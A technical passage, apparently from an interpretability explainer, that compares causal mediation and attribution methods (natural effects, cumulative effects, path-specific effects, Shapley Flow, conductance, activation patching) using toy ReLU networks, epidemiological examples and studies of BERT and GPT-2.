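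Intermediate answers are possible too. If we hold the direct input at a value c between 0 and 1 and switch m from 0 to 1, y rises from 0 to c. Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, objects to the natural indirect effect because holding the direct input at a reference value doesn't really switch off the direct route, and the result depends on the value. In the two-route network, the direct connection keeps adding c to the sum inside the ReLU, which brings m closer to the threshold. m also gets credit c on a path that raises the direct input to c, then raises m, and then finishes raising the direct input. So Peña is, in effect, objecting to the arbitrary choice of a path.

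### Reporting the interaction separately

We don't have to give the interaction to either route. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, reports it as a third part:

total effect = pure direct effect + pure indirect effect + mediated interaction

"Mediated" means that the interaction arises because x changes the mediator. For the two-route network, the decomposition is 1 = 0 + 0 + 1. This describes an AND gate well, since neither route has an effect alone.

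The interaction can also be negative. If the output is min(1, d + m) and d and m both go from 0 to 1, either route alone raises the output to its maximum of 1. Both pure effects are 1, both total effects are 0, and the decomposition is 1 = 1 + 1 − 1. A share such as "100% direct" means little here, because the mediated share would also be 100%.

VanderWeele later split the pure direct effect into two parts as well, which gives four in all. Gao and colleagues write them as follows, where m* is a fixed reference level for the mediator that the researcher chooses:

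- The *controlled direct effect*, y(x₁, m*) − y(x₀, m*), involves neither mediation nor interaction.
- The *reference interaction* is the pure direct effect minus the controlled direct effect. It involves interaction but no mediation.
- The *mediated interaction* involves both.
- The *pure indirect effect* involves mediation but no interaction.

The reference interaction is zero when m* equals the mediator's baseline value. This holds for the two-route network if x starts at 0 and m* = 0. To see what the reference interaction adds, suppose x starts at 3/4 instead, so the mediator starts at 1/2 and y rises from 1/4 to 1.

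| Part, with m* = 0 | x from 0 to 1 | x from 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0 | 0 |
| Reference interaction | 0 | 1/4 |
| Mediated interaction | 1 | 0 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0 | 1/2 |
| Total effect | 1 | 3/4 |

In the right-hand column, the pure direct effect of 1/4 is all reference interaction. The direct input raises y only because m is already at 1/2 before x changes. If m were at 0, raising the direct input from 3/4 to 1 would not change y.

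The four-way version is more informative, but it depends on the reference level m*. If we choose m* = 1/2 for the change from 0 to 1, the controlled direct effect becomes 1/2 and the reference interaction becomes −1/2, while the other two parts stay the same. The three-way version doesn't need a reference level, but it depends on the baseline. If x starts at 1/2 instead of 0, y still rises by 1, but the pure indirect effect becomes 1/2 and the interaction falls to 1/2.

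### Reversing and splitting a change

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, argue that direct and indirect effects should have two properties that the total effect has. Under *skew-symmetry*, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect. Under *additivity*, the effects of two successive changes sum to the effect of the whole change. Pearl's natural effects have neither property when the direct and indirect routes interact.

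For the first problem, Kawakami and Tian use a model of smoking, where x is the number of cigarettes, m is blood pressure and y is the severity of heart disease. Apart from random noise, m = x and y = xm. When x goes from 0 to 1, the pure direct effect is 0 because m is held at 0, so the whole increase in heart disease is attributed to blood pressure. When x goes from 1 back to 0, the pure direct effect is −1 because setting x to 0 makes the product 0 whatever m is, so none of the decrease is attributed to blood pressure.

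The two-route network has the same problem because the upward and downward calculations follow different edge paths. Both move the direct input first, which takes us through (1, 0) on the way up and (0, 1) on the way down. If we lowered m first instead, we would retrace the upward path, and every credit would just change sign.

Kawakami and Tian say that such paradoxes don't invalidate the natural effects as causal quantities, which seems right. In an AND gate, raising the direct input alone from (0, 0) has no effect on the output, while lowering it alone from (1, 1) reduces the output to 0. These results conflict only if we read them as shares of the same change.

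The second problem appears when we split an interval. Let m = x and y = x²m, and let x go from −1 to 1, so y also rises from −1 to 1. The table gives the direct credit first, then the mediated credit.

| Change in x | Direct input first | Average of both orders | Cumulative effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| 0 to 1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| −1 to 1 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 4/3, 2/3 |

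If the direct input moves first, the effect is entirely direct over the first half of the change and entirely mediated over the second half. Over the whole change, it is entirely mediated, because moving the direct input from −1 to 1 returns x² to its starting value, so y doesn't change until m moves.

Averaging over the two orders gives each route its Shapley value, which is its pure effect plus half the interaction. The average is skew-symmetric because reversing the change swaps the two edge paths. But it isn't additive, since the direct credits for the two halves of the change in the table sum to 1, while the direct credit for the whole change is 0.

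Additivity also fails in the two-route network. If we split the change at x = 2/3, where y begins to rise, all four outputs are 0 on the interval from 0 to 2/3, so neither route gets any credit. From 2/3 to 1, the direct input rises by 1/3 and m rises by 2/3, and y rises by their sum in either order. The direct input's credits on the two intervals therefore add up to 1/3, but averaging over the two orders for the whole change gives it 1/2.

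The interaction is 0 on both of these pieces but 1 on the whole interval, because the whole interval includes combinations that neither piece contains, such as a direct input of 1 with m at 0. A large interaction between two endpoints therefore doesn't mean that the routes interact strongly at the states the network passes through.

### Effects that accumulate along the way

The third column of the table comes from Kawakami and Tian's replacement for the natural effects. They measure the direct and indirect effects of a very small change in x, starting from the value that the mediator really has at that x, and add these up over the interval. For a deterministic network, the two local effects are

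local direct effect = ∂y/∂d(x, m(x))

local indirect effect = ∂y/∂m(x, m(x)) · m′(x)

where m(x) is the mediator's activation at input x and m′(x) is its slope. By the chain rule, they sum to the slope of y. The *cumulative* direct and indirect effects are their integrals from x₀ to x₁, so these sum to the total effect. Swapping the limits of an integral changes its sign, which gives skew-symmetry, and integrals over adjacent intervals add up, which gives additivity.

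For y = x²m with m = x, the local direct effect is 2xm = 2x² and the local indirect effect is x². Their integrals from x = 0 to x = 1 are 2/3 and 1/3. These match the credits that a and b receive in a²b along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the direct input and m follow that same line when m = x.

The order of switching no longer matters because the interaction shrinks faster than the step. In a smooth network, a step of size h in x has an interaction of roughly ∂²y/∂d∂m · m′(x) · h². An interval of length 1 contains 1/h such steps, so their total interaction is proportional to h and vanishes as the steps get smaller. With ten equal steps from 0 to 1 in the x²m example, the direct credit is 0.615 if the direct input moves first in every step and 0.715 if m does. The average is 0.665, close to the limit of 2/3. Kawakami and Tian use such sums when x has ordered levels and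 can't vary continuously.

Their definitions average over a population, because patients differ and the models contain noise. In a network with fixed weights and a single input, there is nothing to average over, and the cumulative indirect effect is exactly the conductance of m. To see this, let the input move at a constant speed, x = x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀), with t going from 0 to 1. Then dx = (x₁ − x₀) dt, and m moves at the speed dm/dt = m′(x)(x₁ − x₀). So

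cumulative indirect effect = ∫ ∂y/∂m · m′(x) dx = ∫₀¹ ∂y/∂m · dm/dt dt

The right-hand side is the path formula that Shrikumar and colleagues derived for conductance in 2018. The cumulative direct effect is likewise the credit of the skip connection, so in the two-route network the direct route again gets 1/3 and m gets 2/3. If several inputs move together, the same argument applies with t as the single input, but the credits then depend on the path we choose for the inputs.

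Two lines of work therefore led to the same formula. Dhamdhere and colleagues started from integrated gradients, while Kawakami and Tian started from mediation analysis and looked for effects that don't depend on how we divide or reverse a change. This gives conductance a justification independent of the axioms for input credits. If we want credits to be additive and to match the local effects when the change is very small, the integral is the only possibility in a smooth network with one input, because the local effects fix the rate at which each credit grows. Additivity alone doesn't rule out other formulas, since a rule that always gives the whole change to m is also additive.

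### The differences in real data

Kawakami and Tian also compared the methods on the Framingham Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease in a Massachusetts town. They used 224 male smokers under 50 who had not reached high school level in their education. The input was cigarettes per day, the mediator was body mass index (BMI) and the output was heart rate. In their fitted model, going from 20 to 40 cigarettes a day raises heart rate by 0.524, which the methods divide as follows:

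| Method | Direct | Through BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes first, then BMI | 0.955 | −0.431 |
| BMI first, then cigarettes | 0.363 | 0.161 |
| Average of both orders | 0.659 | −0.135 |
| Cumulative effects | 0.586 | −0.062 |

Even the sign of the mediated effect depends on the order. Splitting the change at 30 cigarettes also alters the averaged result. The averaged effects through BMI are 0.052 for the first ten extra cigarettes and −0.134 for the next ten, which total −0.082 rather than the −0.135 obtained without the split. The cumulative effects for the two halves are 0.060 and −0.122, which sum to the unsplit value of −0.062.

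These results provide little evidence about smoking, because the 95% confidence interval for the total effect runs from −1.544 to 2.241 and the intervals for all the direct and indirect effects also include zero. But noise does not explain the disagreement between the rows, because all four methods divide the output of the same fitted model.

### When the cumulative effects mislead

The cumulative effects need a smoothness condition. Kawakami and Tian send one value of x over the direct connection and another to the mediator, and require the average output to be differentiable in each value, with continuous derivatives. The two-route network fails this condition because m has a kink at x = 1/2 and y has one at x = 2/3, but isolated kinks don't matter because single points don't affect an integral. A curve that runs along a kink is a problem, as it is for any path method.

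Jumps are a more serious problem. Suppose m is 0 up to x = 1/2 and 1 after that, and y = xm. Then y jumps from 0 to 1/2 at x = 1/2 and rises smoothly to 1 as x goes to 1. The integrals miss the jump, as they do with decision trees, so they give 1/2 to the direct route and 0 to m unless we credit the jump to m separately. If x is a category with no natural order, such as a patient's blood group, there are no intermediate values to integrate over. The natural effects are still defined, because they depend only on the two endpoints.

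The cumulative effects also depend on how the network behaves at inputs between the endpoints, even if we never use those inputs. If we replace m = ReLU(2x − 1) with m = x in the two-route network, the four outputs for x going from 0 to 1 stay the same, and so do all the pure, total and interaction effects. The cumulative credits, however, change from 1/3 and 2/3 to 1/2 each, because m now rises at the same rate as the direct input. This dependence makes sense if x is a dose or a brightness that can take any value, but it is hard to see why m's activation at x = 1/2 should matter if x is a switch that is either on or off.

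A mediator can get credit even if its activation is the same at both endpoints, which makes its pure and total indirect effects both 0. This happened earlier with the neuron v, which switched on and then off again.

Most of all, we lose the link to a single experiment. The pure direct effect is how much the output would change if x changed and m stayed at its baseline, which is what the drug manufacturer wants to know about the headaches. The total indirect effect is how much output we would lose by resetting m. In the two-route network, these effects are 0 and 1. The cumulative direct effect of 1/3 matches neither, and y would not reach 1/3 with m held at 0. It is a share of a change that both routes produced together, added up over many small changes in x. Kawakami and Tian define these shares for one mediator and leave several mediators to future work.

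## Credit for whole routes through several layers

With a single mediator, a neuron's credit also tells us which route carried it. This stops being true when one mediator feeds another, because several routes can then run through the same neuron. The smallest example has two hidden neurons:

m₁ = x

m₂ = ReLU(x + m₁ − 1)

y = ReLU(x + m₁ + m₂ − 2)

As x goes from 0 to 1, m₁, m₂ and y all go from 0 to 1 as well. The input reaches the output over four routes:

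- x → y
- x → m₁ → y
- x → m₂ → y
- x → m₁ → m₂ → y, the long route

### Switching on one route at a time

Holding a hidden neuron constant can't isolate the effect of the long route, because both m₁ and m₂ have to change for the route to affect the output. Pearl therefore intervened on connections instead of neurons. We send new values along the connections we choose and baseline values along all the others. The resulting change in output is the *path-specific effect* of the chosen connections ("path" here means a route).

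For the long route, m₁ receives the new x and becomes 1. m₂ receives 1 from m₁ but still 0 from x, so it stays at ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. The output neuron receives the baseline values of x and m₁ and a 0 from m₂, so it stays at 0 and the path-specific effect is 0.

One formula covers every combination of routes. Let a, b, c and d be the values of x that we send along the four routes, in the order of the list. Then

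F(a, b, c, d) = ReLU(a + b + ReLU(c + d − 1) − 2)

If each value is 0 or 1, the inner ReLU gives 1 only when c and d are both 1, and the output is 1 only when a, b and the inner ReLU are all 1. So the output is 1 only when all four routes are on.

Path-specific effects have pure and total versions, just as direct and indirect effects do. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) shows that the pure effect of any set of routes and the total effect of the remaining routes add up to the whole change in output. In this network, each individual route has a pure effect of 0 and a total effect of 1.

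Counting the versions in between, *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* finds eight versions of each route's effect, one for each way of setting the other three routes. Picking one version per route gives 8⁴ = 4,096 possible sums. Only 24 of these equal the total effect in general, one for each of the 4! orders in which we can switch on the routes one at a time. In the four-route network, the last route to switch on gets the whole credit of 1. Each route is last in 6 of the 24 orders, so its average credit is 1/4.

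This average is the Shapley value with routes as the players. The same paper proposes it as a summary but reports no known experiment that would measure it with two or more mediators, although there is one for a single mediator. The paper also recommends reporting how much the versions vary. This is useful here because seven versions of each route's effect are 0 and one is 1, so none is close to 1/4.

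The paper also warns against using only the versions with all other routes at baseline. Albert and Nelson had computed each of these as a proportion of their sum, which needn't equal the total effect. In the four-route network the sum is 0, so the proportions are undefined.

### The recanting witness

To isolate the long route, we had m₁ send its new value to m₂ and its baseline value to y. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. A variable R is a recanting witness if we choose a route from the input through R to the output but leave out another route from R to the output.

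Their example is AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS patients. In their model it can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it has to affect survival directly as if the patient had taken AZT, and through antibiotics as if the patient had not. The same question about painkillers has no recanting witness. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers in this model, so we can block that whole route where it leaves AZT.

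Avin and colleagues proved that when there is a recanting witness, we can't work out the effect from data without further assumptions, even if we have the results of every possible experiment. Their proof uses two models that agree on all experiments but disagree about the effect. We can think of them as two populations, each made up of three equal groups of patients, who may have a symptom with or without a drug:

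| Group | First population: without drug, with drug | Second population: without drug, with drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no, yes | yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, no | yes, no |
| 3 | yes, no | no, no |

In both populations, the drug reduces the share of patients with the symptom from 2/3 to 1/3. No experiment can tell the populations apart, because we see each patient either with the drug or without it.

Suppose that a second mediator copies the symptom, and that a bad outcome follows if the symptom or its copy is present, or if a fair coin lands heads. To isolate the route from the drug through the symptom and its copy to the outcome, we give the copy its value with the drug and keep the symptom's direct input to the outcome at its value without the drug. In the first population, at least one of these two values is always "yes", so the bad outcome is certain. In the second, both are "no" for a third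 of patients, and half of those avoid the bad outcome because the coin lands tails, so its probability is 5/6. Without the drug, the probability is 5/6 in both populations. The effect of the route is therefore 1/6 in the first population and 0 in the second.

We can handle a recanting witness in a network by recording both values of m₁ and giving a different one to each of two copies of it. The function F does this with b and d.

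Copies also let us choose sets of routes that we can't choose under Pearl's definition. Suppose two connections enter a neuron and two leave it. If we want to pair the first connection in with the first one out, and the second with the second, we have to choose all four, which also opens the two crossed routes. If we give each route its own copy of the neuron, we can open any set of routes. But the number of routes grows quickly. Three mediators, each connected to all later ones and to the input and output, give 8 routes and 8! = 40,320 orders in which to open them.

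Researchers without access to the weights have to ask a different question, for example by merging the routes that share the witness. Opacic (2026), in *Where Do the Returns to Schooling Come From?*, explains that standard decompositions treat all routes through the first mediator as a single effect, which here would combine x → m₁ → y with the long route.

Another option is to replace one of the witness's two values with a random draw, called a *recanting twin*, from the values that similar people have. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, compared this with the original definition in four simulated scenarios with 320 settings. The two definitions ranked routes differently in 15% to 56% of cases and gave an effect different signs in 5% to 43%. The disagreement depended strongly on the correlation between the witness's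 values with and without treatment, which can't be determined from the data. For a network with a fixed baseline and input, each neuron has only one value to draw, so the definitions agree.

But the two values of m₁ don't determine the order in which to switch on the routes. The average of 1/4 also assumes that the four routes should count equally, although two of them leave x by the same connection.

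### Connections as players

Only three connections leave x. If we treat everything after them as a black box, the output needs all three, and the Shapley value gives each 1/3. The average over the 24 orders instead gives the connection from x to m₁ 1/2, because it carries two of the four routes. So the credit for this connection depends on whether we treat the later layers as a black box, even though the network is the same.

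*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) introduces a method that avoids this. It is designed to explain predictions from features that affect one another. In the paper's running example, the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, both of these wet the pavement, and a model predicts whether the pavement is slippery. The players are the connections, or *edges*, of the causal graph. Until we switch on an edge, we compute the variable it points to using the baseline value of the variable it starts from.

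The method switches on edges by *depth-first search*:

1. Pick an order for the edges that leave each variable.
2. Switch on the first edge that leaves the input, and update the variable it leads to.
3. Before returning to the input, follow that variable's own outgoing edges, in their order, all the way to the output.
4. Whenever the search reaches the output, credit the change in output to every edge on the route it has just followed.
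5. Return to the input and do the same for its remaining edges.
6. Repeat for every choice of orders and average the credits.

In the four-route network, the edges leaving x have 6 possible orders and those leaving m₁ have 2, making 12 combinations. The two routes through m₁ are always adjacent. As before, the last route gets all the credit. The routes x → y and x → m₂ → y are each last in 4 of the 12 combinations, and the two routes through m₁ are each last in 2.

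| Route | Average over 24 orders | Shapley Flow |
|---|---|---|
| x → y | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x → m₁ → y | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| x → m₂ → y | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| x → m₁ → m₂ → y | 1/4 | 1/6 |

An edge's credit is the sum of the credits of the routes that use it. The edge from x to m₁ gets 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3, the same as when the rest of the network was treated as a black box. Every hidden neuron also passes on exactly the credit it receives, which Wang and colleagues call conservation of flow. For instance, m₂ receives 1/3 from x and 1/6 from m₁, so its edge to y gets 1/2.

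Their main axiom is *boundary consistency*. A boundary divides the graph into a part that we examine in detail and a part that we treat as a black box. The four-route network has three boundaries, just after x, m₁ and m₂, and they cut 3, 4 and 3 edges respectively. The edge from x to y crosses all three. Because the output needs every edge that crosses a boundary, computing a separate Shapley value at each one splits the credit equally among its edges, so the edge from x to y gets 1/3, then 1/4, then 1/3. Boundary consistency requires an edge to get the same credit at every boundary it crosses. Depth-first search achieves this because all the consequences of one change reach the output before anything upstream changes again.

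Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency, linearity, completeness at every boundary and a dummy axiom for edges. They don't need a symmetry axiom, because their setup already averages equally over the permitted sequences of updates. That equal weighting gives each edge leaving x a credit of 1/3, so the theorem doesn't provide a separate reason for that credit.

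It also makes the credits depend on how many edges there are. If we split m₁ into two identical copies, as we did earlier with m, four edges leave x and the output needs all of them. The credit for the edge from x to y then drops from 1/3 to 1/4, although that edge hasn't changed. Boundary consistency can't prevent this, because m₁ has an edge at every boundary, so the split changes every boundary. Counting each variable once may be reasonable for a causal graph whose variables are age and blood pressure, but it is harder to justify for a layer with thousands of neurons, some of them near-duplicates.

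### Credit for nodes that pass on what they receive

The Shapley Flow paper compares its method with several others that give credit to nodes. The differences can be seen in a chain x → m → y, where m = x, y = m, and all three variables go from 0 to 1.

| Method | x | m |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value with x and m as independent inputs to y | 0 | 1 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 1 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
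| Shapley Flow, by outgoing edge | 1 | 1 |

*Asymmetric Shapley values*, proposed by Frye and colleagues in 2019, use only the orders in which causes change before their effects. By the time m's turn comes, x has already changed it, so m gets no credit. *Causal Shapley values*, proposed by Heskes and colleagues in 2020, allow every order, but changing a node also changes everything downstream of it, so in each order the first node to change gets all the credit. Adding another copy to the chain therefore lowers each node's average credit from 1/2 to 1/3. Wang and colleagues object that a variable shouldn't become less important just because the graph includes its effects.

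Shapley Flow gives each of the two edges a credit of 1. This doesn't break completeness, because the edges cross different boundaries, but we can't add their credits.

The choice matters in their data on the survival of 9,932 people. For one person aged 40, compared with a reference aged 35, the ordinary Shapley value gave age a credit of 0.10, and asymmetric Shapley values gave it 0.16. A third method, which fills in missing features from their correlations with the known ones, gave it −0.26, as if being older were protective. Wang and colleagues traced the negative sign to orders in which the person's blood magnesium came before age. The magnesium level suggested someone older than 40, so filling in the true age looked like a decrease in age. They acknowledge that their causal graph for this data is oversimplified. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because its graph is its wiring.

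We could also argue that m deserves nothing, since it adds nothing of its own. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a late train A that delays train B, which in turn delays train C. Their measure credits B only with the delay it adds to what it inherited from A. By that standard, every hidden neuron in a network without random noise gets 0, because the input determines all of them. Janzing and colleagues think different notions of causal influence coexist for good reasons, since they answer different questions.

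### The last layer under each method

Route credits also imply a division among the three connections into y. We can compare this with the methods that work on neurons:

| Method | From x | From m₁ | From m₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh straight line or Shapley value at the last layer | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Conductance | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Average over the 24 orders of routes | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Shapley Flow | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

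Every row sums to 1. The first row is calculated as if the three numbers entering y could change independently, so it ignores how the network computed them. Since y adds them with equal weights and each rises by 1, they get equal credit.

Conductance follows the values that the neurons take as x rises, so it assumes that x and the neurons all change together, at rates determined by the network. m₂ stays at 0 until x reaches 1/2, and y stays at 0 until x reaches 3/4. After that, y = 4x − 3. The connections from x and m₁ each contribute 1 to the slope of 4, and the connection from m₂ contributes 2 because m₂ is rising twice as fast. Multiplying these by the remaining distance of 1/4 gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

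The third row has the same numbers for a different reason. It treats the four routes as equal units, and two of them enter y through m₂.

Shapley Flow treats the edges leaving each neuron as equal units. m₁ gets 1/3 of the credit from x, which is divided equally between its two outgoing edges, so only 1/6 goes directly to y. The other 1/6 goes to m₂, which also gets 1/3 from x. If we split m₁ in two as before and add the credits of the two copies, the Shapley Flow row becomes 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The conductance row stays the same.

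### Multiplying the slopes along a route

We can also divide conductance itself by route. The chain rule gives the slope of y as a sum of products, one for each route. If we keep the products separate and integrate each one, we get

route credit = Δx ∫₀¹ (product of the slopes along the route) dt

where Δx is the distance that the input moves. For the long route, the product is ∂m₁/∂x · ∂m₂/∂m₁ · ∂y/∂m₂. It is 1 while y is rising and 0 before that, so the long route gets 1/4. The other three routes have the same product and also get 1/4 each.

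This is the straight-line method applied to F, with the four routes as coordinates that move together. The average over the 24 orders is the Shapley value of F. The two agree here but differ if m₂ = ReLU(x + 2m₁ − 2). The Shapley value is still 1/4 for each route, because the output still needs all four. But as x rises, y now stays at 0 until x = 4/5 and then has a slope of 5, of which 2 comes over the long route. The integral therefore gives 2/5 to the long route and 1/5 to each of the others.

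*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses products of slopes to study BERT, an early transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for each word at each layer. *Attention heads* move information between words, and a skip connection copies each word's embedding forward.

BERT has far too many routes to examine one by one, so Lu and colleagues group them into *patterns*. A pattern is a list of nodes that stands for all routes passing through them in that order. To compute a pattern's influence, they multiply the slopes along each route, average that product along the straight line from baseline to input, and sum the results over the pattern's routes.

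Their first proposition is that we can compute this sum without listing the routes. We take the full slope from each node in the pattern to the next, multiply these slopes together, and average the product along the line. The proof again uses the chain rule. Each full slope is a sum over all the routes between two nodes, so expanding the product gives exactly one term for each complete route.

In the four-route network, the pattern x, m₂, y covers two routes. While y is rising, the full slope of m₂ in x is 2 and the slope of y in m₂ is 1. Their product is 2, and averaging it over the whole line gives an influence of 1/2, which is the sum of the two routes' credits. The pattern x, m₁, y also has an influence of 1/2. Both patterns contain the long route, so adding their influences would count that route's credit twice.

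To find an influential route, Lu and colleagues start with the pattern that contains only an input word and the output. They try each embedding in the first layer, keep the one that gives the largest influence, and move to the next layer. They then fill the gap between each pair of embeddings with either an attention head or the skip connection. When a word has a negative influence on the output, they look for the most negative pattern instead.

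This search is greedy, so it can miss the strongest route. Suppose one neuron lies on three routes with an influence of 1 each, and another lies on a single route with an influence of 2. The search keeps the first neuron because its routes' influences add up to 3, and it ends with a route of influence 1.

Lu and colleagues ran the search on tests of grammar and sentiment. In one test, BERT had to choose between "is" and "are" after a subject separated from the verb by another clause. Skip connections mostly kept information about whether the subject was singular or plural at the subject's position, until an attention head in the last layer moved it to the verb. Across all tasks, skip connections made up 75.4% of the attention heads and skip connections on the routes the search found.

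The 75.4% figure is a share of the nodes that the search picked, not of the change in output. The search compares each head separately with the skip connection. If the skip connection had a slope of 1 and eight heads had slopes of 0.5 each, the search would pick the skip connection even though the heads together carried four times as much. The result is still good evidence that maps of attention alone leave out an important part of how BERT works, because they don't include the strongest route at most steps.

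The influences also aren't credits that add up to the change in output, because Lu and colleagues don't multiply them by the distance that the input moves. This factor made no difference above because x moved by 1. Suppose x starts at 1/2, where y is still 0. The output rises during the second half of the line, so each route has an influence of 1/2, and the four influences sum to 2 although y rises by only 1. Multiplying each influence by the distance of 1/2 gives 1/4 and restores completeness. In BERT, each word enters as a list of numbers that move by different distances, so we would need to multiply each number's influence by the distance that number moves before adding. This could change which routes rank highest.

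### When only one order is possible

One way to avoid choosing an order is to find a system where only one order is possible. Opacic found one in education, where the question is how finishing high school raises earnings. The mediators are starting college, finishing college and going to graduate school, and nobody can take one of these steps without taking the one before. Opacic calls such mediators *monotone*, which here means that each is 0 whenever the previous one is 0.

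With one mediator, we can usually decompose an effect in two ways, each using a different intermediate output. For the effect of high school on earnings, with college as the mediator, one decomposition uses the earnings of someone who finishes high school but doesn't go to college. The other uses the earnings of someone who doesn't finish high school but goes to college as if they had. The second person can't exist, so we can use only the first decomposition. We therefore calculate the direct effect of high school first and attribute the rest of the total effect to college.

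With more mediators, routes that skip a step also disappear, such as one from high school to a college degree without starting college. With K mediators, K + 1 effects remain, and there is only one way to add them up. Without the condition, there are (K + 1)! orders, even if we merge routes to avoid recanting witnesses. From a survey of young Americans, Opacic estimates that the benefit of finishing high school is overwhelmingly direct, because few of the people concerned would have gone on to the later steps.

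The four-route network appears to meet the condition. When x is 0, so is m₁. When m₁ is 0, m₂ = ReLU(x − 1), which is 0 for every x between 0 and 1. We can therefore apply Opacic's decomposition by switching on x, m₁ and m₂ in turn:

| Values of x, m₁, m₂ | Output | Route that gets the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | x → y |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | x → m₁ → y |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | x → m₁ → m₂ → y |

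The long route gets all the credit, and the route x → m₂ → y doesn't appear, although blocking it would reduce the output to 0.

The decomposition is unique for education because some combinations can't exist, but in a network we can produce any combination by intervening. For example, setting m₁ to 1 while the other connections carry x = 0 gives a well-defined output. Excluding every state that the network doesn't reach without intervention would also rule out the second row of the table, because m₁ always equals x in those conditions. Many people finish high school and don't go to college, so Opacic can observe the corresponding state. The network reaches neither of the two states in which x and m₁ differ without intervention, so we have no similar reason to keep one and discard the other.

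A small change to the weights can also break the condition. If the bias of m₂ were −1/2 instead of −1, m₂ would be 1/2 when x is 1 and m₁ is 0. Transformers may not meet the condition either, because their skip connections let later neurons be active when an earlier one is off.

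## How large the disagreement is in compiled and trained networks

The two-route and four-route networks depend on interaction for their whole output. Language models may depend on it much less. We can check this by measuring a component's pure or total indirect effect, which takes only one extra run of the network.

### Restoring and corrupting a component

The experiment is activation patching, where we overwrite a component's activation with one saved from another run. There are two ways to do it:

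- *Restoring*, or denoising: run the network on the baseline input, but give the component its activation from the actual input. The change in output is the pure indirect effect.
- *Corrupting*, or noising: run the network on the actual input, but give the component its activation from the baseline. The loss of output is the total indirect effect.

In a transformer, the skip connection and the other components in the same layer carry information past the patched component, as the direct input does in the two-route network. They carry baseline values when we restore the component and actual values when we corrupt it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the results of restoring and corrupting the component differ by exactly the interaction between the component and this bypass.

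Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up example to compare corrupting components with restoring them. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", then a neuron recognises the pair and the network outputs "Prize". The baseline is a prompt of random words. Corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring the head does nothing, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough, because its saved activation was computed from both words. Restoring therefore favours late components, which carry the results of everything before them.

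Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe corrupting as the default for ranking components, but *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) uses restoring. It scrambles the pairs in prompts that list opposites, replaces one attention head's activation with its average over intact prompts, and measures how much the right answer gains. It calls the result the "causal indirect effect", so readers have to check the formula to see which effect it is.

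### Two early studies

The first large study of this kind suggested that the choice of direction hardly matters. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for the parts of GPT-2, an early language model, that carry gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%. They then restored neurons and attention heads, so what they call the "natural indirect effect" is the pure indirect effect.

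The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised the researchers. Patching all the attention heads together gave an effect that differed from the sum of their separate effects by only 0.7% to 11.3%. Both results suggest little interaction. But the prompts for the attention heads differed only in a pronoun, "she" or "he", which matters for interpreting the attention-head result.

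McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the opposite in a model with 7 billion parameters. They measured how much each layer adds directly to the score of the model's top answer, and how far that score falls when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. They had expected it to be at least as large, because later layers lose some of their input too. When they replaced the output of attention layer 18, for instance, layer 20 contributed more.

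Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 0.7 for this self-repair, so corrupting a component that adds 1 to a score would make it seem to add only 0.3. The backup works like the OR gate, where breaking one input has little effect because the other is enough.

### What limits the interaction

Vaidvanathan and colleagues work out when the interaction has to be small. At any layer of a transformer, the component's output c and the bypass b are added together in the residual stream, and the rest of the network computes the output Ψ(b + c). Let Δc and Δb be how far each moves between the baseline and the actual input. If Ψ is smooth, then

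interaction = Δcᵀ H̄ Δb

Here H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are b + c in the four runs that define the interaction. This is the area formula again, for lists of numbers instead of single numbers. It follows that

|interaction| ≤ ‖Δc‖ · ‖Δb‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ on the parallelogram)

For example, suppose b and c are single numbers and Ψ(z) = z². The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the interaction is 2ΔbΔc. Choosing a baseline half as far away halves both Δb and Δc, which reduces the interaction to a quarter. The change in output from moving either part alone usually shrinks more slowly, so the two directions of patching agree better with a closer baseline.

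The interaction is exactly 0 if the component or the bypass doesn't move, or if their effects on the output simply add. The two-route network has neither property. Its Ψ(z) = ReLU(z − 1) is flat until z = 1 and then rises, and the two movements of 1 take z from 0 to 2, straight across the kink. (The formula with second derivatives doesn't cover a kink, but the four outputs still give an interaction of 1.)

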